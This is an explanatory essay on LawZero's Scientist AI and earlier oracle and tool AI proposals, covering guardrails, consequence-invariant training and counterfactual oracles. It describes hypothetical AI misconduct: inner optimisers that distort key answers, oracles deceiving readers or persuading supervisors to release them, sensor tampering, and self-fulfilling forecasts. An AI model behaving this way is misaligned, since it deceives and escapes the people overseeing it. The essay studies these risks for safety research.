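# LawZero's Scientist AI and its predecessors: oracle AI, tool AI and AI services

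## What Scientist AI is and how it is meant to avoid having goals

Scientist AI is a design for an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and pursues no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, conceived it, and his nonprofit LawZero is trying to build it. The design belongs to a line of proposals, debated since at least 2011, for getting the benefits of very capable AI without building an agent.

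An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, as a chess program picks moves that lead to a win. An oracle only answers questions. A tool, as Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell used the word, works out options and shows them to a person, who then chooses and acts. Reinforcement learning, a standard way of making agents, trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its outputs or actions.

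LawZero launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), though this figure doesn't show how much LawZero has received. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money would pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership. As of late 2026, LawZero has a research plan, a formal safety argument and large funding commitments, but its papers don't describe a working Scientist AI.

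### The 2025 design

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building an AI that is intelligent but has no goals. They argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and gain power, because both help it achieve almost any goal. They also argue that nobody knows how to write down a goal without loopholes, and that current training gives models goals whether developers want it to or not. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards the models for answers that people like.

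Their design has two parts. A world model proposes theories, meaning cause-and-effect accounts of how the data came about, and gives each theory a weight. The weight is the product of two numbers: how probable the theory makes the data, and a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. An inference machine then answers questions. It takes a question x and a possible answer y, and returns the probability of y. The 2025 paper has no equations, but its description of this step amounts to the following formula, the Bayesian posterior predictive:

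P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T

D is the data, P(T | D) is the weight of theory T given the data, and P(y | x, T) is the probability of the answer if T were correct. (If the question itself carries evidence about which theory is correct, the weights have to take that into account too.)

The averaging is meant for safety. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and under one of them a proposed action is lethal. A network trained in the ordinary way could learn either theory, and if it learned the one in which the action is harmless, it would predict no danger. Averaging over both theories puts the probability that the action is lethal near one half, which is high enough to reject it.

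No computer can sum over all theories, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. The world model generates artificial cases to train the network, much as a Go program can learn from games generated from rules that fit on a page. More computing power should bring the network closer to the one correct probability and so make the system safer, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect it to make agents more dangerous. They admit that researchers have so far used these training methods only on small, specialised theories. As a stopgap, they propose fine-tuning existing language models to estimate the risks of other systems' actions.

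Scientist AI is designed not to be an agent. Building on work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, Bengio and colleagues define agency by three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the range of things a system can do to the world; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They argue that loss of control requires all three, so removing one would avert most of the danger. Scientist AI restricts both affordances and goal-directedness, for redundancy. Its only outputs are probabilities, and its training is supposed to give it no preferences. It also keeps no memory between queries, because a lasting goal needs somewhere to persist.

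Scientist AI's safety depends mostly on its lack of goals, because limiting its affordances gives less protection than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers, and a published forecast can even change the chance of the event it predicts.

### From "someone claimed X" to a released answer

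In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the design and try to show why it should not acquire goals. They start with the training data. Human writing is full of lies, mistakes and ambitions, and a network that learns to continue it learns to reproduce them. They therefore want software to rewrite every source as one of two kinds of record. The software would record direct measurements, the results of completed computations, and proven statements as facts. It would record everything else as a "communication act", which states that a named source made the statement in a particular venue on a particular date.

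In one of the paper's examples, the FAQ of the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The software stores the fact that the society made this claim, a record that is true whether or not the claim is. It enters the claim itself separately, as a statement about the world whose truth nobody has directly observed.

The Explainer, a trained model, then proposes statements that might account for a record. It must include the claim itself, since people often say things because they are true. It might also propose that the society's members distrust official science. The Predictor, the neural network at the centre of the system, assigns each statement a probability. A dropped ball doesn't help test the claim, because it would appear to fall the same way if the ground were accelerating upward. But satellite orbits and the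 slightly weaker pull of gravity on mountain tops fit the claim badly. The Predictor should therefore give a probability near zero that the Earth is accelerating upward, but near one that the society's FAQ says it is.

If studies conflict over whether a compound has some property, the same steps should produce a probability somewhere in the middle. Value judgements are harder. "Red is the best color" is included only as something that somebody said, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise convergence on moral truth.

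During training, the Explainer's proposals give the Predictor practice at judging facts that no record states directly. The training favours facts that explain many records at once, across authors and languages, which is why explanation is expected to prevail over imitation. When a question arrives, the Explainer can also propose several sets of intermediate statements, and the system averages over them, much as a proof sketch can change one's confidence in a conjecture. The truth values always come from the Predictor. An overview on LawZero's *Research* page describes this arrangement as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

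The scaffold, which is ordinary program code, decides what leaves the system. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how probable a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how probable it is if nothing does. The guardrail compares the two probabilities as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it. The Flat Earth answer would presumably pass, but an answer about making a pathogen might be withheld.

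This design has two weaknesses. The 2026 paper states what the record-sorting software must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and sorting the world's text correctly is a large job. The guardrail also relies on the same Predictor whose answers it checks. If the Predictor's harm estimates were wrong in a particular pattern, the guardrail would let through everything it was meant to stop. Most of the paper's mathematics is about how likely that is.

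### Consequence-invariance and the safety bound

The central training rule is that developers train the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior on a fixed dataset and may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out keeping whichever saved version of the network proved most accurate after release, because a version could become the most accurate by making the world easier to predict. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects never feed back into the current training run, although later observations may join the dataset for a future one.

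The formal definition is a symmetry condition on training. If some possible futures are swapped in a way that leaves the past and the prior's probabilities unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend on the published forecast. If an invariant Predictor's forecasts push the number up at −3, they must push it down equally hard at +3. The forecasts therefore cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they could steer it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has.

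(The requirement applies to the training process. A half-trained Predictor will usually break the symmetry through ordinary lopsided errors.)

That leaves the chance that training stumbles on a bad Predictor without anything pushing it there. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Sort all possible Predictors into bands according to training loss, which measures how far they stray from the posterior. Then, at every step of training:

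probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is a cap on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. To use invented figures, if at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band before training, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

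They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

They call the number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. A single internal mechanism that understated one kind of risk could produce all ten thousand errors together, so the estimate needed is how common such mechanisms are, which can't be found by multiplying the probabilities of individual errors. The paper's appendix allows for this problem, since harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie along directions in which Predictors vary greatly with little increase in loss.

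The argument for a small C_bad is that a consequence-invariant process has no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. This is plausible, but reasoning alone cannot rule out accidental correlations.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. They also prove the bound in a few lines of algebra, assuming that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of turning up at the start. They do not prove that either factor is small. They assume that the Predictor converges on the posterior in use, that sentences written as facts keep their intended meaning, and that explanations in terms of facts come to dominate explanations in terms of mere talk. They offer a second argument in case the assumption about C_bad is wrong. With unlimited computing, the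 Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior behind its guardrail is safe. This argument requires a further assumption, because many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to a large risk.

The argument does not cover people misusing an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It also measures harm using the posterior's own probabilities, so it does not count a hazard that the data fail to reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is much stronger than what the theorem shows without those assumptions.

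### Could a goal arise inside the network anyway?

Critics of non-agentic designs have long worried that a network trained to predict could develop goals of its own, and no rule about rewards obviously prevents this. Training selects networks for low error, and a network might achieve that by containing a process that pursues some goal and predicts well because good predictions serve it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed such inner optimisers in 2019. An inner optimiser could give accurate answers as long as accuracy served its goal, then subtly distort a few important ones.

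Bengio and colleagues addressed a version of this problem in 2025, in which a theory explains the data but also carries hidden instructions. They argue that the prior makes such theories unlikely. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so 10 bits of hidden instructions reduce it by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and a scheme for taking over the world would need far more than 10 bits. They also argue that such a theory should fit the data less well, because the network has limited computing power and any it uses for plotting is unavailable for prediction.

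The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the agent is added to a theory that already works without it. Paul Christiano, whose 2016 essay Bengio and colleagues cite for the worry, was instead considering a short theory of a world that contains agents, who then deliberately produce the right predictions. Such a theory need not be longer than competing theories in which no agent does this. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

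The prior penalises long theories, but it does not directly penalise anything in the weights of the neural network that approximates the posterior, which is where an inner optimiser would sit. The 2026 paper therefore distinguishes between a hostile agent in a theory and a hostile process in the weights. If a theory containing a hostile agent came to dominate the posterior, the agent should show up in the Explainer's proposals, and the Predictor would assign high probability to the harms such an agent causes, which would make the guardrail stricter. A hostile process in the weights would instead make the Predictor depart from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that, to do damage, this process must either leave traces in the explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of false harm estimates. Training penalises those errors, and the bound is supposed to make such patterns rare.

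This is a better reply than the one about bits, since it addresses the network that would run. But it raises the same questions about C_bad and R_shell. A process that erred only on a few decisive queries would add little to the average loss, and could fall in a band full of good Predictors. The paper requires training to give real weight to safety-relevant queries, which increases the loss from such errors, but it doesn't show that the increase is large enough. The paper also acknowledges that a network might hold knowledge it never expresses in words. It describes the problem of extracting this knowledge, known as eliciting latent knowledge, as only partly solved, and claims that its guarantee doesn't need a full solution.

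### Tests and acknowledged debts

Experiments could reduce some of this uncertainty, but neither paper reports any on the design. The 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to future work and suggests where to begin. Researchers could check whether a Predictor gives consistent answers across paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They could also train many networks and look for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none would not establish it.

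In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers: the 2025 plan, a non-technical overview, and an experimental study that does not test Scientist AI. The study found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers disturb their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. This finding is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training.

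The 2025 paper describes Scientist AI as similar to the oracles that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied in 2012 and that Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke studied in 2017. It also cites the 2012 paper for the concern that agency could emerge unexpectedly. It cites the 2017 paper for the point that an oracle acts on the world through its users, and for the idea of asking about a world in which the answer has no influence.

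Of the two, the 2026 paper cites only the 2012 work, mostly to mark a difference. It describes earlier oracle research as trying to contain an already formed superintelligence, whereas LawZero wants to train the system inside the box so that preferences are unlikely to develop at all. It credits the idea of disconnecting a system from the effects of its answers to a 2017 paper on containment by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy.

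Neither paper's reference list includes Karnofsky, although the 2025 paper lists "tool" as the first of its three uses for Scientist AI. Both lists also omit Gwern Branwen, the essayist who argued that tools would lose out to agents, and Eric Drexler, who proposed many narrow AI services in place of one general agent. Bengio and his co-authors may well have read all three, but they credit none of them in either paper.

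## Oracle AI: Armstrong's question-answering designs

Oracle AI is the only one of the older proposals that LawZero credits. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, describe an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky counted Karnofsky's tool AI as a kind of oracle too.) Armstrong and his colleagues worried that a superintelligent system could steer the future according to flawed goals, and preventing this in general had proved harder than expected. An oracle looked like an easier case because its designers can isolate it, limit it to one output channel and have a person read each answer before anyone acts on it. Flawed goals should matter less in a system with so few ways to pursue them.

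They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Even a perfectly isolated oracle affects the world through people who read its answers and act on them. An oracle that favoured some outcome could promote it by deceiving its readers or by giving advice with side effects that nobody notices. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk a supervisor into releasing it, often successfully. These role-playing games are weak evidence about how machines would behave, but they give some reason not to rely on the reader as a safeguard.

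Confinement limits an oracle's actions without changing its incentives. Rewarding the oracle only for accuracy doesn't solve this problem when giving an answer can make it true.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody reads the oracle's forecast or if the forecast is low. A high forecast, say above 50%, starts a run on the bank and raises the chance to 95%. Researchers call a forecast a performative prediction when it changes the chance of the event it predicts.

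The developers reward the oracle with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward when the forecast equals the true probability. A common rule imposes a penalty of (F − o)², where o is the forecast and F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. An oracle that forecasts the true probability p receives an average penalty of p × (1 − p). If it publishes an accurate forecast of 5%, the average penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. An accurate forecast of 95% has the same average penalty, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the forecast that makes the bank likely to survive.

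The problem would be worse if the run made failure 99% likely. The penalty for forecasting 99% would then be only 0.0099, and the reward would favour the forecast that destroys the bank. This could happen even if the oracle had no wish to escape or to harm the bank. An oracle rewarded for accuracy scores higher when the world is easier to predict, and here its forecast can make the world easier to predict.

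### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed two oracles for a deliberately pessimistic case. They treat the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would eventually lead to its release, and that release would bring the highest reward available. Such an oracle would give that answer to any question.

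Their counterfactual oracle removes the payoff. After the oracle has written its answer, chance decides whether anyone will read it. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs: nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated scorer waits for the real outcome and pays the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

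where S is the proper scoring rule and I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise.

In the bank example, suppose the oracle's forecast has a 1% chance of being erased. When it is erased, nobody reads it, so the bank has a 5% chance of failing whatever the oracle wrote. The average penalty is then 0.0475 for a forecast of 5% and 0.8575 for a forecast of 95%. Multiplying by the 1% chance of erasure reduces these to 0.000475 and 0.008575, but the penalty for the high forecast is still 18 times as large, so the oracle answers 5%. In the other 99% of cases, people read that answer, nobody panics, and the risk stays at 5%. The oracle also has no incentive to give manipulative answers, because they work only when someone reads them, and the oracle gets no reward in those cases.

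Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from unread forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have made a profit of 6, a correct counterfactual forecast is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment doesn't test the safety claim. It does show the design's drawback, which is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer.

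The design also requires an episodic reward, meaning one that doesn't depend on anything that happens after the oracle's current episode ends. The oracle must be unable to influence the automated scorer. Developers must specify the question precisely enough for the scorer to judge the answer, and the outcome must occur even when nobody has read the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased.

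Using several oracles can break the design. Suppose that when the first oracle's answer is erased, staff ask a second oracle the same question and publish its reply. The first oracle is then rewarded based on a world where people do read a forecast. If it predicts that the second oracle will publish 95%, its own best answer is also close to 95%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again after an erasure.

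Learning could also be slow. With a 1% erasure rate, 10,000 separate episodes produce about 100 scored ones, and a higher rate means throwing away more answers. The developers can partly offset this by asking many questions in one episode and adding up the scores. But people can't use the design to predict what will happen once they act on its answer, which is often what they want to know.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

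The second design lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The developers write a list of permitted answers, none of which could plausibly lead to the oracle's release. The list could be as short as "yes" and "no". For more general questions, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

For example, the oracle could be given a list of companies and asked whose shares will do best over the next week. If the list has n companies and the chosen one finishes in place r, the reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The oracle can also be asked some less clear-cut questions. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.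 The funder's judgement of which is better, and by how much, can be entirely subjective.

This oracle also needs separate episodes. If it optimized for rewards from later episodes, it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose five bits is the longest message the developers trust, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message.

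Limiting an oracle to short answers doesn't solve the bank problem. An oracle allowed to say only "fail" or "survive" would be right 95% of the time whichever word it chose. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent, and the bank question isn't one of them. An oracle limited to short answers also can't usefully provide a long proof or a design for a machine, unless people can break the work into small pieces and verify each before asking for the next.

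### What Scientist AI does with the same problem

In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues put the counterfactual in the question itself. Users could ask for a prediction about a world in which Scientist AI does not exist, or has no effect on anything else. Asked about the bank in this way, a good Predictor answers 5%, and nobody has to discard any answers. But the counterfactual oracle learns from cases in which nobody read its forecast, whereas Scientist AI has to infer what would happen without its influence. If its model of why bank runs start is wrong, its counterfactual answer will be wrong too, and there may be no trials with unread forecasts to expose the mistake. As a partial remedy, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues suggests staging toy situations in which a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, and adding the results to the training data.

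That paper also takes on the harder question of what to publish when publication matters. It treats a published prediction as an intervention, something set from outside whose effects the Predictor must estimate. A forecast q is self-consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, y the event, x the context, and "do" marks the intervention. In words, q must still be the Predictor's estimate once it has allowed for the effect of publishing q.

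For the bank, 5% and 95% both satisfy this condition, so the scaffold must choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. If the developers have listed bank failure as a harm, the scaffold publishes 5%. The guardrail gives further protection, since publishing 95% would raise the log-odds of failure by about 5.9 compared with publishing no forecast.

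The fictional companies show how far this differs from the 2017 design. For the company that would have made 6, the self-consistent forecast is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast comes true, but only because publishing it raises the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 is wrong, but publishing it changes the profit less.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a forecast above 50% prompts a government rescue, so that the bank has a 95% chance of failing after a low forecast (or none) and a 5% chance after a high one. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish the forecast with the smallest mismatch. Here that is a forecast of about 50%, which is wrong by about 45 percentage points on either side of the cutoff. The counterfactual oracle would publish 95%, which would be wrong by 90 points but would prompt the rescue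 and probably save the bank.

A scaffold that picks between self-consistent forecasts is also picking between outcomes, so the system again has some agency. Bengio and colleagues accept this and argue that the agency belongs in code that people can inspect. That is better than leaving the choice to an unexamined quirk of a neural network, but it works only if someone has specified a sensible criterion. "Choose the less harmful one" gives little guidance when each of two forecasts would cause a different candidate to win an election. The 2025 plan suggests that a guardrail should withhold election forecasts that would influence the result.

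### Does training "within the box" make a difference?

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues contrasted confining a finished superintelligence with their own plan to "train the AI within the box". The contrast is fair to the 2012 paper, which starts from a powerful system whose goals may be flawed and discusses how to control it. It fits the 2017 paper less well, because Armstrong and O'Rourke also want to shape the oracle's incentives, and their toy network learned only from outcomes that its answers could not have affected. LawZero's consequence-invariance rule has a similar purpose.

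Armstrong and O'Rourke's approach differs from LawZero's in what it assumes about the system inside. They assume an agent that would escape if doing so increased its reward, and they set the rewards so that escaping doesn't. Their argument holds for any level of intelligence, provided that the agent maximises the specified reward within its own episode. If training instead produced an agent that cared about what happens after its shutdown, the zero reward would not deter it from manipulating its readers. LawZero tries to prevent such a goal from forming, which would be a deeper kind of safety if it worked. But the case for it depends on estimates of how rare dangerous Predictors are, and nobody has measured their frequency.

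Scientist AI also keeps much of an oracle's confinement. The Predictor has no memory between queries, which resembles the separate episodes in Armstrong's 2017 designs. Each of its answers is a single probability with a fixed number of bits, similar to an item from a short list of permitted answers. Scientist AI differs from those designs in that its scaffold can send the Predictor a great many queries and release the Explainer's statements along with the probability.

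### From oracle to guardrail

An oracle can also answer questions about an action an agent proposes to take. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, so that a guardrail can reject it if the risk is too high. This work is the mathematical link between the oracle tradition and Scientist AI's guardrail.

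The guardrail's problem is like taking advice from a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates can hide the danger if that member is in the minority, so the guardrail should use the estimate of the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by their posterior probability. Keep a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The result is then

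true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every action, as long as α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, and so stays above α. Since the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always stays in the set.

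The bound holds even if the data aren't independent samples from an unchanging source. (For data that are, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that uses a single cautious theory, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.) However, the true theory must be among those considered, and the bound can require extreme caution. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail must take some very unlikely theories into account.

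In the experiment, an agent plays a slot machine with ten arms and a hidden rule that determines their average payouts. If a payout is too high, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's reward conflicts with its safety. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and threshold. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over theories. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

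The theorem is sound, but it offered no clear practical advantage over averaging, even in a toy world with at most 1,024 theories. The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses averaged probabilities, so the 2024 bound doesn't cover it.

Bengio and colleagues also consider tampering with the sensors that record harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both in consideration and could block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm. The counterfactual oracle design has no such defence and relies on its scorer being secure.

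They end with six open problems. Developers need to limit overcaution, estimate the posterior efficiently, and find the cautious theory quickly enough to use it while the system runs. They also need to work with partial theories, because a full theory of the world is too large, and to turn descriptions of harm in ordinary language into something that can be given a probability. The last problem is error in the estimator, including the risk that an agent learns to exploit its loopholes. The later design proposes ways to handle partial theories (the Explainer's short sets of statements) and harm described in words. It leaves adversarial queries for future work, so the loophole problem remains open.

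### A system with theories about itself

The 2025 plan describes Scientist AI as having no situational awareness, meaning it doesn't understand what it is or what situation it is in. Some early readers objected that a system powerful at generating hypotheses about the world will also form hypotheses about itself. If its forecasts move markets, the best explanation of market prices includes those forecasts and the system that made them. The objection applies even if the system has no hidden goal. If the Predictor slightly underestimates how strongly traders react to it, its forecasts could push prices in the same direction month after month, much as if it were pursuing a goal.

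By 2026 the design requires some self-modelling, because the Predictor has to estimate what will happen if the scaffold publishes a particular answer, and so must represent its own published answers as causes. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an answer's effects is different from choosing the answer to bring them about, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent. Learning that the scaffold will publish something may change the Predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. As another safeguard, the 2025 plan lets users ask counterfactual queries about a world without Scientist AI.

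If people decided to do the opposite of whatever the system recommends, an agent pursuing an outcome would change its recommendation to get that outcome anyway, but a system that reports what is true would have no reason to. This distinction is weakest for performative predictions, where the truth depends on the answer. In those cases, LawZero relies on the scaffold to choose the answer.

This doesn't fully resolve the worry about traders. If the Predictor has a single mistaken belief about its own influence, that belief could bias all of its market forecasts at once, and the safety bound excludes harm from a mistake that is also in the posterior.

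## Tool AI: Karnofsky's proposal and the replies

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treated an oracle as an agent whose answers might serve its own goals. Karnofsky argued that designers need not build an agent at all, which is also LawZero's starting point. He developed the idea while considering whether GiveWell should recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded. The institute was studying how to give a superintelligent agent goals compatible with human ones, a project it called "Friendly AI".

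In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed his doubts by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute, and the two then emailed for six weeks. Much of their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) concerns one question. If a computer can calculate what would follow from different actions, why not have it report the results instead of acting on them?

### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

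Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes it as a program that considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Misleading the driver would not advance any goal of the program.

On this account, a tool and an agent begin with the same step: calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A. The tool displays A in a form people can use, along with its likely effects and other actions that score well. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky had written this as a short program, which amounts to

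A = the action a that maximises U(predict(a, D)), followed by report(A)

where U is a scoring function built from the user's request. Change "report" to "execute" and the program is an agent. Karnofsky thought that only the "predict" function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

Karnofsky insisted that a tool AI was different from an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a hostile agent in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas a tool has no wants. IBM's quiz program Watson, for instance, answered aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

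Karnofsky made two claims about tools, and either could be true without the other. One was that they are much safer than agents. A tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no reason to trick anyone, and people can inspect its reasoning and test its advice before relying on it. With a Friendly agent they would get no such practice. Even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the safety argument, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% once somebody switched the agent on. (He admitted that he had no tight argument for this.)

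Karnofsky also claimed that tools should be the default picture of how advanced AI will work. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool. He also thought, without high confidence, that intelligence involves considering and scoring actions before taking any. Programmers who can separate the scoring from the acting can leave out the acting. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend an experiment instead of running one. If developers used it to improve its own code, they could stop after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. Someone might still build an agent to win a race for power, but Karnofsky doubted that anyone so reckless would use Friendliness theory either.

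### Tallinn's loop

Tallinn objected that very little code separates a tool from an agent. Somebody only has to write a "master" program that asks the tool for the best action, carries it out and asks again. His example was a program that keeps asking which data packets to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen. When he asked whether writing such a program would be trivial, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person could.

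Karnofsky worried more about a person using the tool to take over the world, and both men thought that misuse made the tool dangerous. They disagreed about how many people would build the loop. Karnofsky wrote that connecting a car to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, but self-driving cars have since undermined that example.

Tallinn was right about the code. A tool stays a tool only while the people who control it keep choosing the actions themselves, so Karnofsky's safety claim partly rests on a prediction about human behaviour. (Gwern's later case against tools is largely about the commercial reasons to take the person out.)

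Tallinn also asked what was inside the prediction function. He wrote that if it could match the best human teams at every intellectual task, all the potential problems were hidden inside it. He feared, for example, that a system working on a very hard question might seize more computing hardware to answer it. Karnofsky replied that people predict the consequences of actions without performing them, and that a computer could do the same by applying a formula to fixed data. That would address the hardware worry if prediction were a fixed calculation, but Karnofsky had no design for a system that worked this way.

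### Yudkowsky on what the program leaves out

Yudkowsky discussed the same weakness in June 2012, a month after Karnofsky's post, and called the proposal a planning oracle. The *Tool AI* reference page on LessWrong, the forum where both men posted, summarises his reply as a list of ways in which a tool is similarly hard to specify and make safe.

Karnofsky's program loops over all possible actions, which no real planner can do. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much work this leaves out. A computer can work out the exact result of any sequence of turns, yet researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new algorithms, because running human intuition on faster hardware would not have been enough. A tool that planned better than people would have to do similar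 research, and its plans would depend on its shortcuts as well as on the user's request.

Reporting the plan is also difficult. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. Designers could require plans that people understand, but then they would have to define understanding. A formal definition might have the program choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to reality, but the program would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person.

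Yudkowsky used a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program outputs a forecast that death is near and unavoidable. The patient gives up and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost, and the forecast is correct.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks a tool would be simple to build. It is less convincing as an argument that tools are as dangerous as agents, because the program in the example chooses its report based on what the patient will do in response. Karnofsky's tool is supposed to find the best action and then describe it, without scoring the description by how the reader responds. But its designers would still need some standard for what makes a description good.

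### Summaries that omit the harm

Armstrong thought that meeting this standard was nearly the whole problem. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. If it returned a list that included "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", people would choose the cure, and the tool would plainly be safer than an agent. A real plan would be more like a set of instructions to run an algorithm, fund a laboratory and email a politician. People could not see where these steps led, so they would have to trust the AI's summary.

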